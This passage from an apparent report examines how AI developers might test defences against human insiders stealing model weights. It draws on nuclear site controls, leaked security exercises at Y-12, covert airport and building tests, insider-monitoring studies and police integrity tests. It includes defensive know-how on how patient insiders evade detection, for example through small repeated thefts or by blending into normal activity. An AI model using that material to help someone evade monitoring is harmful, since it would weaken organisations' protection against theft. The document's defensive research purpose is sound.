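Some insiders only pass on information. Others, called active insiders, steal material, disable alarms or open doors, and may be willing to use force. The IAEA expects a non-violent thief to risk setting off an alarm, but to stop if someone is likely to identify them. It therefore regards the thief as neutralised once identified.

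### Two-person rules and material accounts

The IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in a site's inner area. One way to provide it is the two-person rule, under which nobody works there alone. Each person must be able to see the other and the material clearly, and know enough to recognise an unauthorised action. The rule stops working if the pair become complacent, as old friends might, so managers should rotate the teams. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Materials Control and Accountability* (2011) includes a two-person rule among the controls for Category I, the most sensitive class of material.

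Nuclear sites also record the type, quantity and location of their nuclear material and compare the records with what is physically there. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees civilian sites. Under its *Material Control and Accounting* (2024), inspectors check that a site can detect loss, theft or diversion in good time.

A patient insider may try to stay below the limits of this system by taking a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted theft. The NRC tells inspectors that a theft of low-enriched uranium small enough for one or two people to carry out matters only because the thief could repeat it until the total was large. It considers the ability to detect multiple thefts as important at sites with small quantities as at sites with large ones.

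Repeated thefts give a site more chances to detect them. If each removal has an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, a thief who makes ten removals has a 40 per cent chance of being detected at least once, and one who makes fifty has a 92 per cent chance. But if each amount is too small for the instruments to register, only a comparison of totals over a longer period will reveal the loss. Linwei Ding's uploads went unnoticed for a year, which suggests that each was too small to trigger Google's alarms.

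### How sites test insider controls

The IAEA recommends evaluating a site by pairing each target with a particular kind of insider. The site lists every action that person would need to take and every control they would meet. It then runs performance tests to measure what it doesn't know, such as how likely a control is to detect the action and how quickly anyone responds. For example, a site might ask a technician with normal access to carry a harmless test source past the radiation detector at an exit.

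The method is weaker against an insider who spreads the steps over months and takes them in an unexpected order, because a timeline of the attack may not be useful. Groups of insiders are even harder to test for, because there are too many combinations of access, authority and knowledge to cover. The IAEA suggests that sites evaluate the measures that make collusion difficult, such as dividing up duties and information.

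In August 2026, the US Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons sites, replaced several security orders, including *Physical Protection Program* (2021), with the less prescriptive *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026). The design basis threat remains the baseline description of likely attackers at the weapons sites, while the department's other sites develop their own. Contractors must still run a programme to check that their security works, but its content now depends on the wording of each contract.

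A separate order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Insider Threat Program* (2024), covers personnel. Each site has a working group of security, personnel, computer security and counterintelligence staff. A central office analyses their reports and monitors what users do on classified systems. An AI developer could copy the working group cheaply.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Control and Accountability Assessment Guide* (2016) refers to limited-notice performance tests, which staff get little warning of. But the published accounts of the department's tests mostly concern armed attackers. *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, cites unnamed government sources who thought the guards could not have protected Y-12's uranium from terrorists. These anonymous accounts are weak evidence about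 the guards, and because the test was a mock assault, they don't show whether an employee could have walked out with the uranium.

### The leaked exercise at Y-12

On 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12 defended the site against four simulated attacks. Each live test cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so Y-12 ran most scenarios on a computer and tested only some of them live. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four, so the site manager became suspicious when they won all four.

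The manager asked the DOE Office of Inspector General for help. The office's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two guards had watched the computer simulations of all four scenarios the day before. The guards denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. But the simulations showed the early events that distinguished each scenario, so anyone who had watched them could tell which attack was beginning. The inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

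The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that since the mid-1980s, managers had told guards in advance which building and wall the attackers would target, and whether there would be a diversion. In late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly received such details about three weeks before an exercise, which left time to prepare a special plan.

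Managers also allegedly replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones for the exercises and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Some guards allegedly tampered with the laser equipment that registers when a participant has been "shot".

The evidence for this longer history is weaker than the evidence about June 2003. The inspectors found the witnesses credible, but no documents supported or refuted their accounts. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor, denied sharing protected information. They pointed out that training focused on the site's most vulnerable places, which the tests also targeted, so a colleague could have mistaken ordinary preparation for a leak. But Wackenhut had acknowledged the use of standby guards, and had responded by starting exercises from a record of where everyone was at a given moment.

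Wackenhut helped to plan the tests in which its own guards took part, and the department's evaluation of the company's work affected its fee. The inspector general recommended stronger barriers between planners and defenders, and asked managers to check whether the leaks undermined earlier judgements about the guards.

The Y-12 tests simulated outsiders, but the leaks were an insider problem, because people with authorised access to the test plans allegedly passed them to people who shouldn't have had them. An AI developer's monitoring team might be tempted in the same way if its managers' bonuses depended on exercise results.

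A leaked test is hard to spot because the result looks like success. Suppose defenders catch half of all simulated thefts when they don't know about the test, and all of them when they do. If one test in five leaks, their apparent success rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If half of the tests leak, it rises to 75 per cent. The company may then give fewer resources to the team that most needs them.

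The site manager caught the leak only by comparing the result with a prediction. A company can make the same comparison if its testers write down, before they start, which steps they expect the defenders to notice. It can also log who opens the test plan. If the defenders then do surprisingly well, the company can quickly check that log instead of investigating months later.

### A second leak at the same site

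In 2012, a test leaked again when the Department of Energy (DOE) inspected Y-12's security organisation after a break-in at the site. It was a written test of the guards' knowledge. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) came out within two months of the start of the inspection.

Federal officials had sent the test in an encrypted email to the company that ran the site. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, that company forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, and it eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a training aid. The email included no specific instruction to keep the test secret.

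The document's heading identified it as a test key. Supervisors told inspectors they hadn't noticed the heading, an explanation the inspector general found "not to be credible", Oak Ridge Today reported. But he could not disprove their claim that they had not meant to cheat. The inspectors had to postpone and rewrite the test. The contractor, the same company as in 2003 under a new name, later lost the Y-12 contract.

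Encryption didn't help in this case because the leak came from authorised recipients. Trusted agents at an AI developer should therefore avoid sending test plans through the ordinary management chain, where each manager may see a good reason to forward them to the team being tested.

### Access to secured airport areas

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security has repeatedly tested whether unauthorised people can reach the secured parts of airports. The inspector general's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Secured Airport Areas* (2012) reported weaknesses at the airports tested and made six recommendations to the Transportation Security Administration, which agreed with three, partly agreed with two and rejected one.

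The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) later told Congress that the weaknesses could have given people without clearance unrestricted, unaccompanied access to aircraft and checked baggage.

The next published round of tests, reported in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019), again found weaknesses at access points and in the procedures for using them. The TSA accepted all six of the report's recommendations, which covered procedures, technology, training and good practice from industry.

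The public summaries give no failure rates. The number of tests in 2012, the airports' names and the detailed results are classified or restricted, and the details of the 2019 results are also secret. It is sensible to keep a working route to an aircraft secret, but without failure rates outsiders can't tell whether the testers got through once or almost every time, or whether security improved between the two rounds.

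It is also unclear whether the testers posed as airport staff. In an earlier round in 2006, testers apparently carried fake IDs, which would bring those tests closer to an insider exercise. But Defense Daily reported that some airport security directors realised that undercover testing was under way and told TSA officials, who alerted field staff across the country. The alert described the testers' methods and one of the testers.

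Unlike a guard who studies a test in advance, someone who circulates such a warning may be doing the right thing, because a stranger with a fake ID could be a real attacker. An AI developer therefore shouldn't teach staff to keep quiet when they suspect a test. It can instead include a trusted agent among the people who receive such reports, so that it can count the first warning as a success and pause the test before the warning spreads.

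Security Operations, the TSA office that sent the alert, also ran its own covert test programmes. *Aviation Security* (2019), testimony by Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said the TSA was moving these programmes to its inspection office to improve the testing and make the data more valid. The move separates the people who run the tests from the people who run the checkpoints, following the same principle as the recommendation at Y-12.

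### Guards at federal buildings

In 2024, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) entered 14 federal buildings as ordinary visitors, each time trying to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. Guards missed the item in 13 of 27 tests (48 per cent), according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025).

GAO did not choose the buildings at random, so the rate doesn't necessarily apply to the thousands of others. Even a random sample of 27 tests would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 31 to 66 per cent. The Federal Protective Service, which oversees the guards, had run many more tests of its own. In the 488 usable records GAO found from 2020 to 2023, guards had also missed the item about half the time. In 53 earlier tests by the Service, which GAO reported in 2010, guards had missed it 35 times. Guards may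 have improved since, but the tests may not have been equally difficult.

The agency learned little from its failures because it recorded their causes too vaguely. It gave "human factor" as the cause in more than 80 per cent of the cases GAO reviewed, including some that were equipment problems and others in which a guard had found the item but failed to notify anyone. Retraining did not always match the failure. Some guards who missed a mock explosive, for example, were trained in how to screen sensitive areas of the body.

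An AI developer would make the same mistake if it blamed a missed theft on human error. Training an analyst won't help if the alert never reached them. Government Executive (2025) reported that the House of Representatives had voted 402–0 for a bill that would require the agency to analyse its covert tests in a standard way and require guard companies to retrain staff who fail.

GAO's later tests at medical facilities for military veterans had worse results. *Facility Security* (2026) reports that investigators carried a knife into each of 30 facilities and staff did not detect it at any of them. The main reason was missing equipment, since 28 of the facilities had no metal detector and another was not using the one it had. At the remaining facility, the detector went off, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator.

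The investigators also tried to enter non-public areas at 16 of the facilities and succeeded at eight, reaching areas including staff offices, storage areas and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors stopped them at five. These attempts resemble the badge test suggested earlier for the closed areas of AI companies' offices, except that a real employee's badge would open more doors and make colleagues less suspicious.

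### How much these tests reveal about insiders

Covert tests provide direct evidence about insider controls only when the attacker is a real insider or an outsider posing as staff. None of the tests in the table is known to have used a real employee as the attacker.

| Test | Role of the testers | Public result | Bearing on insider controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, 2003 | Armed outsiders | Guards won all four scenarios after a leak | Indirect: authorised people mishandled the test plans |
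| Airports, 2006 | People with fake IDs | Officials revealed the testers' methods | Possibly direct, but the leak spoiled the test |
| Airports, 2012 and 2019 reports | Unauthorised people; not public whether they posed as staff | Weaknesses found; numbers secret | Unclear |
| Federal buildings, 2024 | Visitors | Item missed in 13 of 27 tests | Slight |
| Veterans' facilities, 2026 report | Visitors | Knife missed in 30 of 30; non-public areas entered at 8 of 16 | Slight, mainly from the attempts to enter non-public areas |

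The previous section's tests from inside computer networks are therefore better evidence for an AI developer, even though the people who protect nuclear sites have thought about insiders for longer.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Material accounting can reveal a theft of uranium because the stolen material is missing from the inventory. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to measure how much data leaves the servers and total it across users and months, as RAND's output limits would do.

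Stolen model weights are also harder to recover than stolen nuclear material. Nuclear sites try to detect theft partly to get the material back. A thief can copy stolen weights within minutes, and the developer can never be sure it has found every copy. An alarm a day after the theft could still help a nuclear site a good deal, but it would mainly help an AI developer identify the thief and fix the vulnerability.

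Nuclear sites can also make insiders pass through a few guarded doors, whereas AI researchers use models all day from their own laptops. Even for nuclear sites' own computers, the IAEA warns that escorts don't give enough protection and that an insider with privileged access might attack several physically separate systems remotely at once. Barriers that slow an intruder down may do nothing against someone who already has the right credentials. For computer systems, the IAEA therefore puts more weight on prevention and, above all, on detection and response.

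A two-person rule for everything would be impractical in this setting. If 100 researchers each started 20 jobs a day on a model, colleagues would have to approve 2,000 jobs a day and would soon do so without checking them.

### What AI developers can still use

The two-person rule suits rare and dangerous actions, such as exporting a model's full weights, raising an output limit or adding someone to the list of people who may copy a model. The IAEA's conditions still apply, so the second person must see exactly what the first is doing and know enough to recognise that it is wrong. A button marked "approve" does not guarantee this. In an exercise, a cooperating engineer could ask to export dummy weights to an unusual destination and give a poor reason. The company would record whether the second person asked any questions, and could repeat the test with a close colleague and with a stranger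 in that role.

Exercises at AI developers should also copy the goal of identifying the insider, by measuring how long the security team takes to name the person responsible. If an alarm traces a large download to an account shared by twelve engineers, the team has detected the theft but still doesn't know who committed it. Shared accounts also weaken deterrence if the IAEA is right that non-violent insiders mainly fear identification.

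The Energy Department's 2026 order requires sites to consider "roll-up", in which a thief gathers enough lower-category material to reach a more sensitive category. An insider can similarly piece together algorithmic insights from many individually harmless documents, so a company that tests access to each document separately will miss the problem. The company could let a tester collect only low-sensitivity documents for a month, then ask a senior researcher how much of a secret project the collection reveals.

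Emergency procedures are also worth testing. The IAEA warns that an insider might invent an emergency to distract colleagues, or use a drill as cover, and it advises sites to check people for nuclear material even when they leave during a simulated evacuation. At an AI developer, the equivalent is an outage in which engineers receive extra permissions to make repairs quickly. During a planned outage drill, a tester with those permissions could try to open the dummy weights. The company would then check whether the permissions expired on time and whether anyone reviewed how the tester had used them.

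Physical searches matter mainly in the few places where staff work directly with model weights on an isolated network. A guard there might search bags for storage devices as staff leave. In covert tests, federal guards often missed larger items such as batons, and a drive that could hold a compressed model is smaller than that. The company would do better to use computers that cannot write to portable drives and treat the search as a second barrier.

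## How well does monitoring detect people playing insiders?

In the best published tests, monitoring software detected most of the people playing insiders, but it also flagged many innocent colleagues. One system, tested on a working company network, caught the players on 16 of the 19 days they were active and flagged an average of 23 other employees a day. A laboratory test that tracked eye movements caught fewer than half of its players. Several recent studies use language models as detectors but test them on records from invented companies.

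Caputo, Maloof and Stephens point out in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* that even correctly set permissions don't stop a rogue employee who needs the information for their job. Monitoring therefore matters at AI developers, where many researchers need sensitive information for their work.

### The ELICIT test on a working network

*elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes a system for detecting employees who read things they were allowed to read but had no reason to. Sensors recorded how more than 3,900 people on a corporate network searched, browsed, downloaded and printed over 284 days. The system's 76 detectors each flagged one kind of odd behaviour, such as searching for the word "proprietary", and the system combined their alerts into a threat score for each user.

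The players were red team members who knew how insiders behave and how investigators pursue them. They used their own accounts during their normal working lives. Each received a scenario based on public cases, such as a disgruntled employee who gathers sensitive documents before leaving. The instructions specified what to steal but not how to do it or how long to take. Players were told not to mix ordinary work with the theft. An intermediary added the players' records to everyone else's and told the researchers only which month to search.

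The system detected the players on 84 per cent of their active days. About 1,548 people used the network on an average working day, so the 23 innocent people flagged made up 1.5 per cent. Maloof and Stephens call this significantly better than the usual practice at the time, including random audits and checks on the volume of activity, but they give no figures for those methods.

The 19 days came from only six attempted thefts. The system caught five of the six on at least one day, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 36 to 99 per cent. Maloof and Stephens left out two other attempts because a settings error had routed the traffic around the sensors. That is fair for measuring how good the detectors are, but a company that had lost its files would count both as misses, making the result five out of eight.

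The system completely missed one attempt, in which the player took proprietary software from an internal repository. The sensors recorded the activity, but the researchers had built their detectors for documents. On the two days of the theft, the player ranked only 149th and 238th for suspicion. This miss matters more to an AI developer than the others, since much of what it wants to protect is code.

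Administrative staff made up 10 per cent of users but caused 39 per cent of the false alarms, because their work took them into many parts of the organisation. AI researchers who read across many projects could trigger false alarms for the same reason. Analysts could clear each false alarm quickly, but at 23 a day they would have more than 5,000 to clear in a working year.

### The same task with honest and dishonest intent

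The ELICIT test compared players with people doing their ordinary jobs, so it can't show whether the software detected theft or just an unusual task. *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) addressed this by randomly assigning 61 employees of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, to two groups that were given nearly the same task.

All participants were told to imagine that they were short of money. In the scenario, the malicious group had accepted a better-paid job on condition that they brought inside information about a sensitive contract. The benign group had to research a topic for an important team and could earn a promotion. Participants had ten hours over seven days on a monitored laptop. They had agreed to the monitoring, but a cover story about testing security software hid the reason for it. The person running the sessions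 did not know the hypotheses either.

The malicious group handed over an average of 375 megabytes, against 69 for the benign group. The malicious group also searched more and kept whole documents, while the benign group selected and organised what they found. Caputo and colleagues measured these differences but not a hit rate, so it is unclear how many honest employees would be flagged by an alarm based on the differences. The instructions may explain part of the gap, because someone told to research a topic will naturally summarise it, while someone told to bring information to a new employer may assume that more is better.

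MITRE later repeated the design with 150 employees in its offices in 2018 and 150 working remotely in 2021. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes the 2021 version, in which participants also sent sensitive internal information out of the network. Some pretended to do this for a government customer, and others, including a group with deep security expertise, for a competitor. MITRE concluded that software for spotting anomalies and software for blocking data loss did not help detect insider risk.

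A further analysis, MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), helps to explain why. Logs often showed the data leaving, but malicious transfers looked much like legitimate ones, and many broke no rule. The researchers checked nearly six million sequences of actions and found only 13 that might help to identify the malicious group. Because they checked so many, some of the 13 could be due to chance. MITRE advises companies to look for risky combinations of activity, in any order, before the data leaves. Its public summaries give no hit or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't judge how well this advice works.

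An AI developer can easily use the same kind of comparison group. Half of the cooperating employees could gather the dummy files while posing as thieves, and the other half could gather them for an approved project. If the security team flags both halves equally often, it can detect file gathering but can't distinguish theft from approved work.

### Invented thefts in real company records

The US defence research agency DARPA took another approach in its programme Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS). *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a test that used records from about 5,500 people at an undisclosed organisation, with roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. A red team wrote records of invented thefts, based on known cases, and added them to the records of real employees, without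 anyone acting as an insider. The researchers learned which employees' records had been changed only after submitting their results.

In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal intellectual property and start a company. The red team altered the September 2012 records of 13 people across 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day).

Papers in this field often report a number called the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that software will rank a randomly chosen insider day as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary day. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One of the best methods scored 0.97 in September, which sounds close to perfect. But a month holds well over 100,000 ordinary user-days, and even a small share of them can bury the insiders. A method with a much lower AUC was far more useful to an analyst with limited time:

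| Method, September 2012 | AUC | Insider days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | 0.970 | 2 of 98 | 3 of 98 | 72 of 98 |
| Detector for a leader recruiting colleagues to steal | 0.806 | 9 of 98 | 43 of 98 | 48 of 98 |

Analysts using the general detector would have to review about 250 user-days every working day to catch 72 of the 98 days. The specialised detector ranks 43 of the 98 within its first 500 user-days, which means reviewing about 25 each working day. It did well because its designers, without knowing the red team's scenario, had imagined a very similar theft. A detector based only on web use did no better than guessing, because these thefts involved little browsing.

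A company can't know in advance which theft to prepare for. A 2014 follow-up by Young, Memory and colleagues, *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, therefore combined many detectors and tested them over eight months on 27 invented cases. The best single detector changed from month to month, but the combination always came within 10 per cent of it, with an AUC that ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. In April 2013, a detector not shown in the table ranked one day of a conspirator's activity first among all the month's user-days. Analysts often need only one such lead, because they can then check whom that person has been writing to.

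Anomaly detection looked promising in ADAMS, but MITRE found it unhelpful. Their different comparison groups probably explain much of the difference. ADAMS compared thefts with colleagues' normal work, where a sudden burst of file copying stands out, while MITRE compared thefts with honest people's work on the same unusual task. MITRE's comparison is closer to the problem AI developers face, because many honest people there do unusual tasks.

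### Prompts that make insiders react

From 2016 to 2019, the intelligence research agency IARPA ran SCITE, a programme that tried to provoke insiders into revealing themselves. IARPA's *Scientific Advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation* (2021) summarises the programme. Employees receive a prompt that honest staff will probably ignore. For example, a hint that certain file searches may be noticed might make a spy stop searching, but means little to someone searching for work.

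*Eye Tracking the Insider Threat* (2019) reports eight of these experiments from the University of Central Florida. Players worked in a simulated bank or intelligence office. Those in the insider role played US agents under cover in a foreign organisation, while a control group did matching but legitimate work. The researchers told players that a camera was following their eyes and that suspected insiders would face severe penalties.

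In one test, the software flagged anyone whose gaze rested on parts of the screen for longer than a set time after a prompt. It caught 46 per cent of the people playing insiders and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the control group. At those rates, a company with 1,000 employees and one insider would wrongly flag about 90 people and have a 46 per cent chance of flagging the insider. If the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing the results, the software would probably do worse with new people.

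Email prompts can help detect insiders without cameras. In *Using alternate reality games to find a needle in a haystack* (Matthews, Wasko and colleagues, 2021), participants played both an honest employee and an insider in a realistic office game. The prompts that best distinguished the two roles offered a chance to gather information. Players were significantly more likely to take most of these chances when playing the insider. For example, they were more likely to apply for an administrative post that came with more access. At an AI developer, this prompt could cause false alarms, because ambitious researchers might apply for such a post too.

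IARPA reports that a US government body and a commercial organisation have deployed SCITE's methods, but not whether they caught anyone.

### Decoy assets

A decoy asset is also a kind of prompt, but the insider has to find it. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey, notes that researchers have studied masqueraders, who use someone else's account, more than traitors, who misuse their own. A masquerader on an unfamiliar computer has to open files to find out what they are, and so may open a decoy. An employee who has worked on a project for years may know that the file doesn't belong there. Good results against masqueraders would therefore not resolve the doubts that many of RAND's experts expressed about decoys.

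Honest employees sometimes open decoys by accident. A company can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm only after someone has opened two. Suppose it has 1,000 employees and four decoys. In a given month, an honest employee has a 0.5 per cent chance of opening each decoy, and a thief has a 60 per cent chance. If one opening raises the alarm, the company catches 97 per cent of thieves and gets about 20 false alarms a month. If it waits for two, it catches 82 per cent and gets a false alarm about once every seven months. The calculation treats each opening as independent, though someone who copies a whole folder may open several decoys at once.

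*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) analyzes this trade-off with a mathematical model, not tests on people. Waiting for more evidence can lower the total expected loss, but if a theft would do far more harm than a false alarm, it can be better to act the first time someone opens a decoy. This seems true of model weights, because a thief may already have the real file by the time they open a second decoy. To find out how often honest staff open its decoys by accident, the company can record openings for a few months before connecting them to an alarm.

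### Student games, invented companies and language models

Most research groups can't get records like those in ADAMS, so they rely on public datasets. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) found no comprehensive, public real-world dataset. It describes a widely used synthetic dataset with 3,995 normal users and five insiders, one of whom carries out only four malicious actions. With only five insiders, each one missed lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

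*The Wolf of SUTD (TWOS)* (Harilal, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) describes a five-day competition that collected data from 24 students. Six teams played rival companies, and the rules rewarded both normal work and malicious acts. The students produced 320 hours of activity, including 18 hours as masqueraders and at least two cases of a traitor. The competition supplied data for testing detectors but did not measure how often a detector would catch the malicious acts. Some students also tried to knock rivals' systems offline, which a thief hoping to go unnoticed would be unlikely to do.

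More recently, the *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025) drew on a 30-day exercise in which people with technical backgrounds carried out insider attacks. The dataset's normal activity came from a simulation, and it also includes synthetic events from the older dataset. A detector could therefore score well by learning to distinguish human activity from simulated activity.

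Some newer studies use language models instead of human players. In *Chimera* (2025), agents built on language models simulate the insiders. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) had language models write system logs in which 1 per cent of the entries showed signs of an insider, then asked language models to find those entries. A model may do well at this partly because it recognises another model's writing style.

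*OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested ten language models on 2,904 records from a synthetic company. Ordinary code tracked the facts and language models supplied only the wording, so the answer key is reliable. The models were about equally good at picking out suspicious records, but split into a stronger and a weaker group when they had to reach a verdict. A company choosing a model should therefore test it on whole cases.

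About 3.6 per cent of those records were relevant to a threat. In one of the ADAMS conspiracies, the figure was roughly 0.0003 per cent, or one record in 300,000. A language model that handles the synthetic company's records well could still overwhelm a real security team with false alarms. An AI developer could test this by adding the records of a staged theft to its own logs, as ADAMS did, and counting the alerts the model raises each day.

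| Study | Who played the insiders | Compared with | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maloof and Stephens | Red team using their own accounts | Colleagues' ordinary work | 16 of 19 days | 1.5% of users a day |
| Caputo and colleagues, 2009 | Employees in a malicious role | Employees given a similar task with honest intent | Not measured | Not measured |
| MITRE, 2021 | Employees, some with security expertise | Employees given a similar task with honest intent | Not in public summaries | Not in public summaries |
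| Senator and colleagues, general detector | Nobody; a red team wrote the records | Real employees' ordinary work | 72 of 98 user-days | 3 to 4% of user-days |
| *Eye Tracking the Insider Threat* | Players as undercover agents | Players doing matching honest work | 46% | 9% |

### How role play can mislead

Players have little to lose, so a real insider might show more stress than a player, or take much more care. The eye-tracking researchers expected stress to reveal insiders, but changes in attention were a better indicator. The researchers acknowledge that a laboratory may not reproduce the stress of a real crime. The players in their study were also spying for the US government, so they had less reason to feel guilty than an employee betraying colleagues.

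Motive is just as hard to simulate. Caputo and colleagues found that it took a lot of effort and repetition to get participants to understand their roles. A player who will never use the stolen documents has no reason to choose them carefully, which may partly explain why the malicious group took so much. A researcher leaving for a competitor might know which three files matter and take only those, which would be much harder to detect.

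Players also know they are being monitored. Even in the 2009 study, which used a cover story to hide its purpose, participants had agreed to monitoring. This is less of a problem because employees at AI developers can also expect their employer to monitor them.

The short length of the exercises probably distorts the results most. The ELICIT players were active for one to five days and kept the theft separate from their normal work. Maloof and Stephens note that real cases last days, months or even decades. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for about a year while doing his job. Young and colleagues point out that insiders who start gradually can make their thefts part of the software's baseline for normal behavior.

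The ADAMS red team limited each case to a month, and Young and colleagues defend this limit with a finding that two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month. However, insiders who steal slowly are presumably less likely to become known. The same bias affects the choice of scenarios. ELICIT's developers and its red team worked separately, yet both studied some of the same spies, including Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who were both eventually caught. A test built on past cases measures how well software detects people who resemble known insiders, and those who were never caught may behave differently.

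### Why researchers use role play anyway

Real insider cases are too rare to measure how well monitoring detects them. If a company suffers one serious insider theft every five years, it will need a century to collect 20. Companies could pool their cases, but Caputo and colleagues found that victims are reluctant to share details and that few case studies describe computer use in enough detail. In *A Simulation-Based Approach to Development of a New Insider Threat Detection Technique* (2019), Yerdon, Wohleber and colleagues also defend simulation because studying true insiders is unrealistic, but they accept that laboratory results may not carry over to real workplaces.

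Role play, unlike real cases, also lets researchers know who the insiders are and give an honest group the same task, as MITRE did. A real thief flagged in the ADAMS records would have counted as a false alarm, because the researchers wouldn't have known about the theft.

These advantages make role play good for comparing detectors and finding gaps, such as ELICIT's inability to detect stolen software, but it is much weaker for predicting what share of real thieves a company would catch. If a system misses a volunteer who copies the dummy weights in one afternoon, it would probably miss a patient thief too, but catching the volunteer doesn't mean it would catch the thief. The main exception is a method that depends on fear or guilt, since a real insider feels more of both and could be easier to detect than a player.

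## Can a company test whether its staff would be recruited?

A company can test whether employees report an attempt to recruit them, but it can't reliably find out which of them would accept. Police forces have tried for decades to identify corruptible officers by staging bribes and opportunities to steal. These tests have often caught officers who were already under suspicion, but random tests have caught very few, and the evidence that random tests prevent misconduct is suggestive at best.

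Monitoring can detect a recruited employee only after they start doing something unusual, whereas an employee who reports a recruitment offer may let the company prevent a theft. AI developers therefore have good reason to test how staff respond to such offers, though much depends on the kind of test. RAND's recommendations for SL4 include occasional integrity tests.

### Four different tests

Suppose an AI developer wants to know what would happen if a stranger offered its researchers money for unpublished training methods. It could run any of these tests:

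| Test | Who takes part | What the company records | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting drill | Employees who don't know the approach is staged | Whether they report it, and how fast | Improving training and reporting channels |
| Random integrity test | Employees under no suspicion, who don't know about the test | Whether they take the bait | Estimating how common misconduct is; perhaps deterrence |
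| Targeted integrity test | One suspect or a small group, who don't know about the test | Whether they repeat the suspected behaviour | Gathering evidence about those people |
| Cooperating employee in the role of a recruit | A volunteer who knows everything | Whether controls or colleagues stop the volunteer | Repairing access limits and monitoring |

Because the volunteer's test starts after recruitment has succeeded, it shows what a recruited researcher could take but not who would agree to be recruited.

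A reporting drill and a random integrity test can begin with the same message. In a drill, the tester should stop once the employee has had a fair chance to report the approach, without asking for secrets or pressing for an answer. If the tester carries on until the employee says yes or no, the drill becomes an integrity test, and a yes leaves the company with a record of an employee apparently agreeing to betray it.

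### Random and targeted tests in New York

New York's police department has used integrity tests since a corruption inquiry in the early 1970s. *Testing the Integrity of Police Officers* (Mandić and Djordjević, 2016) reports that the department ran more than a thousand in 1995 and 1996.

*Preventing Police Corruption* (Newham, 2003) records how Charles Campisi, then head of the department's Internal Affairs Bureau, described the method. In one random test, investigators stage a car accident and leave an officer to list the contents of the car, which include cash or drugs, while a hidden camera films the officer. A targeted test can take weeks. In one, two undercover officers rent a flat, pose as a married couple and stage several quarrels, so that the suspect gets used to being called there. On the last visit, the "husband" has fled and the "wife" finds an excuse to leave the suspect alone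 with money or valuables.

*The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, an evidence review from the anti-corruption research centre U4, reports the clearest comparison of random and targeted tests, which comes from a 1996 review by the consultancy KPMG. In 355 random tests involving 762 officers, nobody committed a crime, and there were seven breaches of procedure. In 45 targeted tests, there were 12 criminal failures and one breach of procedure.

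Officers under suspicion should fail more often than randomly chosen ones if the suspicions are well founded, but the random tests were also weaker. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from a Geneva foundation that advises on police reform, reports that in 15 of 40 random tests reviewed, the officers did not appear to notice the bait. Some never left the patrol car. Testers got an officer alone in 18 per cent of random tests and 67 per cent of targeted ones, and an officer has more reason to behave when a colleague is watching.

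These flaws limit what a clean record can prove. No crimes in 355 sound tests would give a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.8 per cent on the share of tests that end in a crime, by the calculation used earlier for caught thefts. If officers missed the bait as often in the whole programme as in the 40 reviewed tests, only about 222 tests counted, and the bound rises to 1.3 per cent. A company with 5,000 staff that tested a different employee in each test and got the same clean record could still have about 65 people who would fail.

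Later figures from New York are inconsistent. DCAF cites police figures of 486 tests in 2002, of which officers failed 54, or 11 per cent. In 2003, Campisi put the annual number of tests at about 1,000, with 12 or 13 criminal failures, 23 to 30 breaches of regulations and six or seven failures by supervisors, for a total failure rate of 4 or 5 per cent. The numbers of failures are close, so the difference in rates probably comes mainly from what was counted as a test.

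Targeted tests don't always produce many failures either. City Journal's *Good Cops* describes tests in which undercover officers insulted police to see whether they would turn violent. The police failed four of roughly 90 tests in a year, even though investigators mostly chose people with a reputation for losing their temper. Such a reputation, however, is weaker evidence than a specific allegation of theft.

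A company that reports only its number of passes can also mislead itself. Inspectors in Oakland, California, asked the city's police for all their integrity tests from 2024 and received 19 reports. The Oakland Office of the Inspector General's *NSA Task 3 C* (2025) found that only one described an actual integrity test. The rest were routine checks, for example of police phones. The department knew of no failures in recent history, which means little if it hardly ran any tests.

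### Results from Australia and Britain

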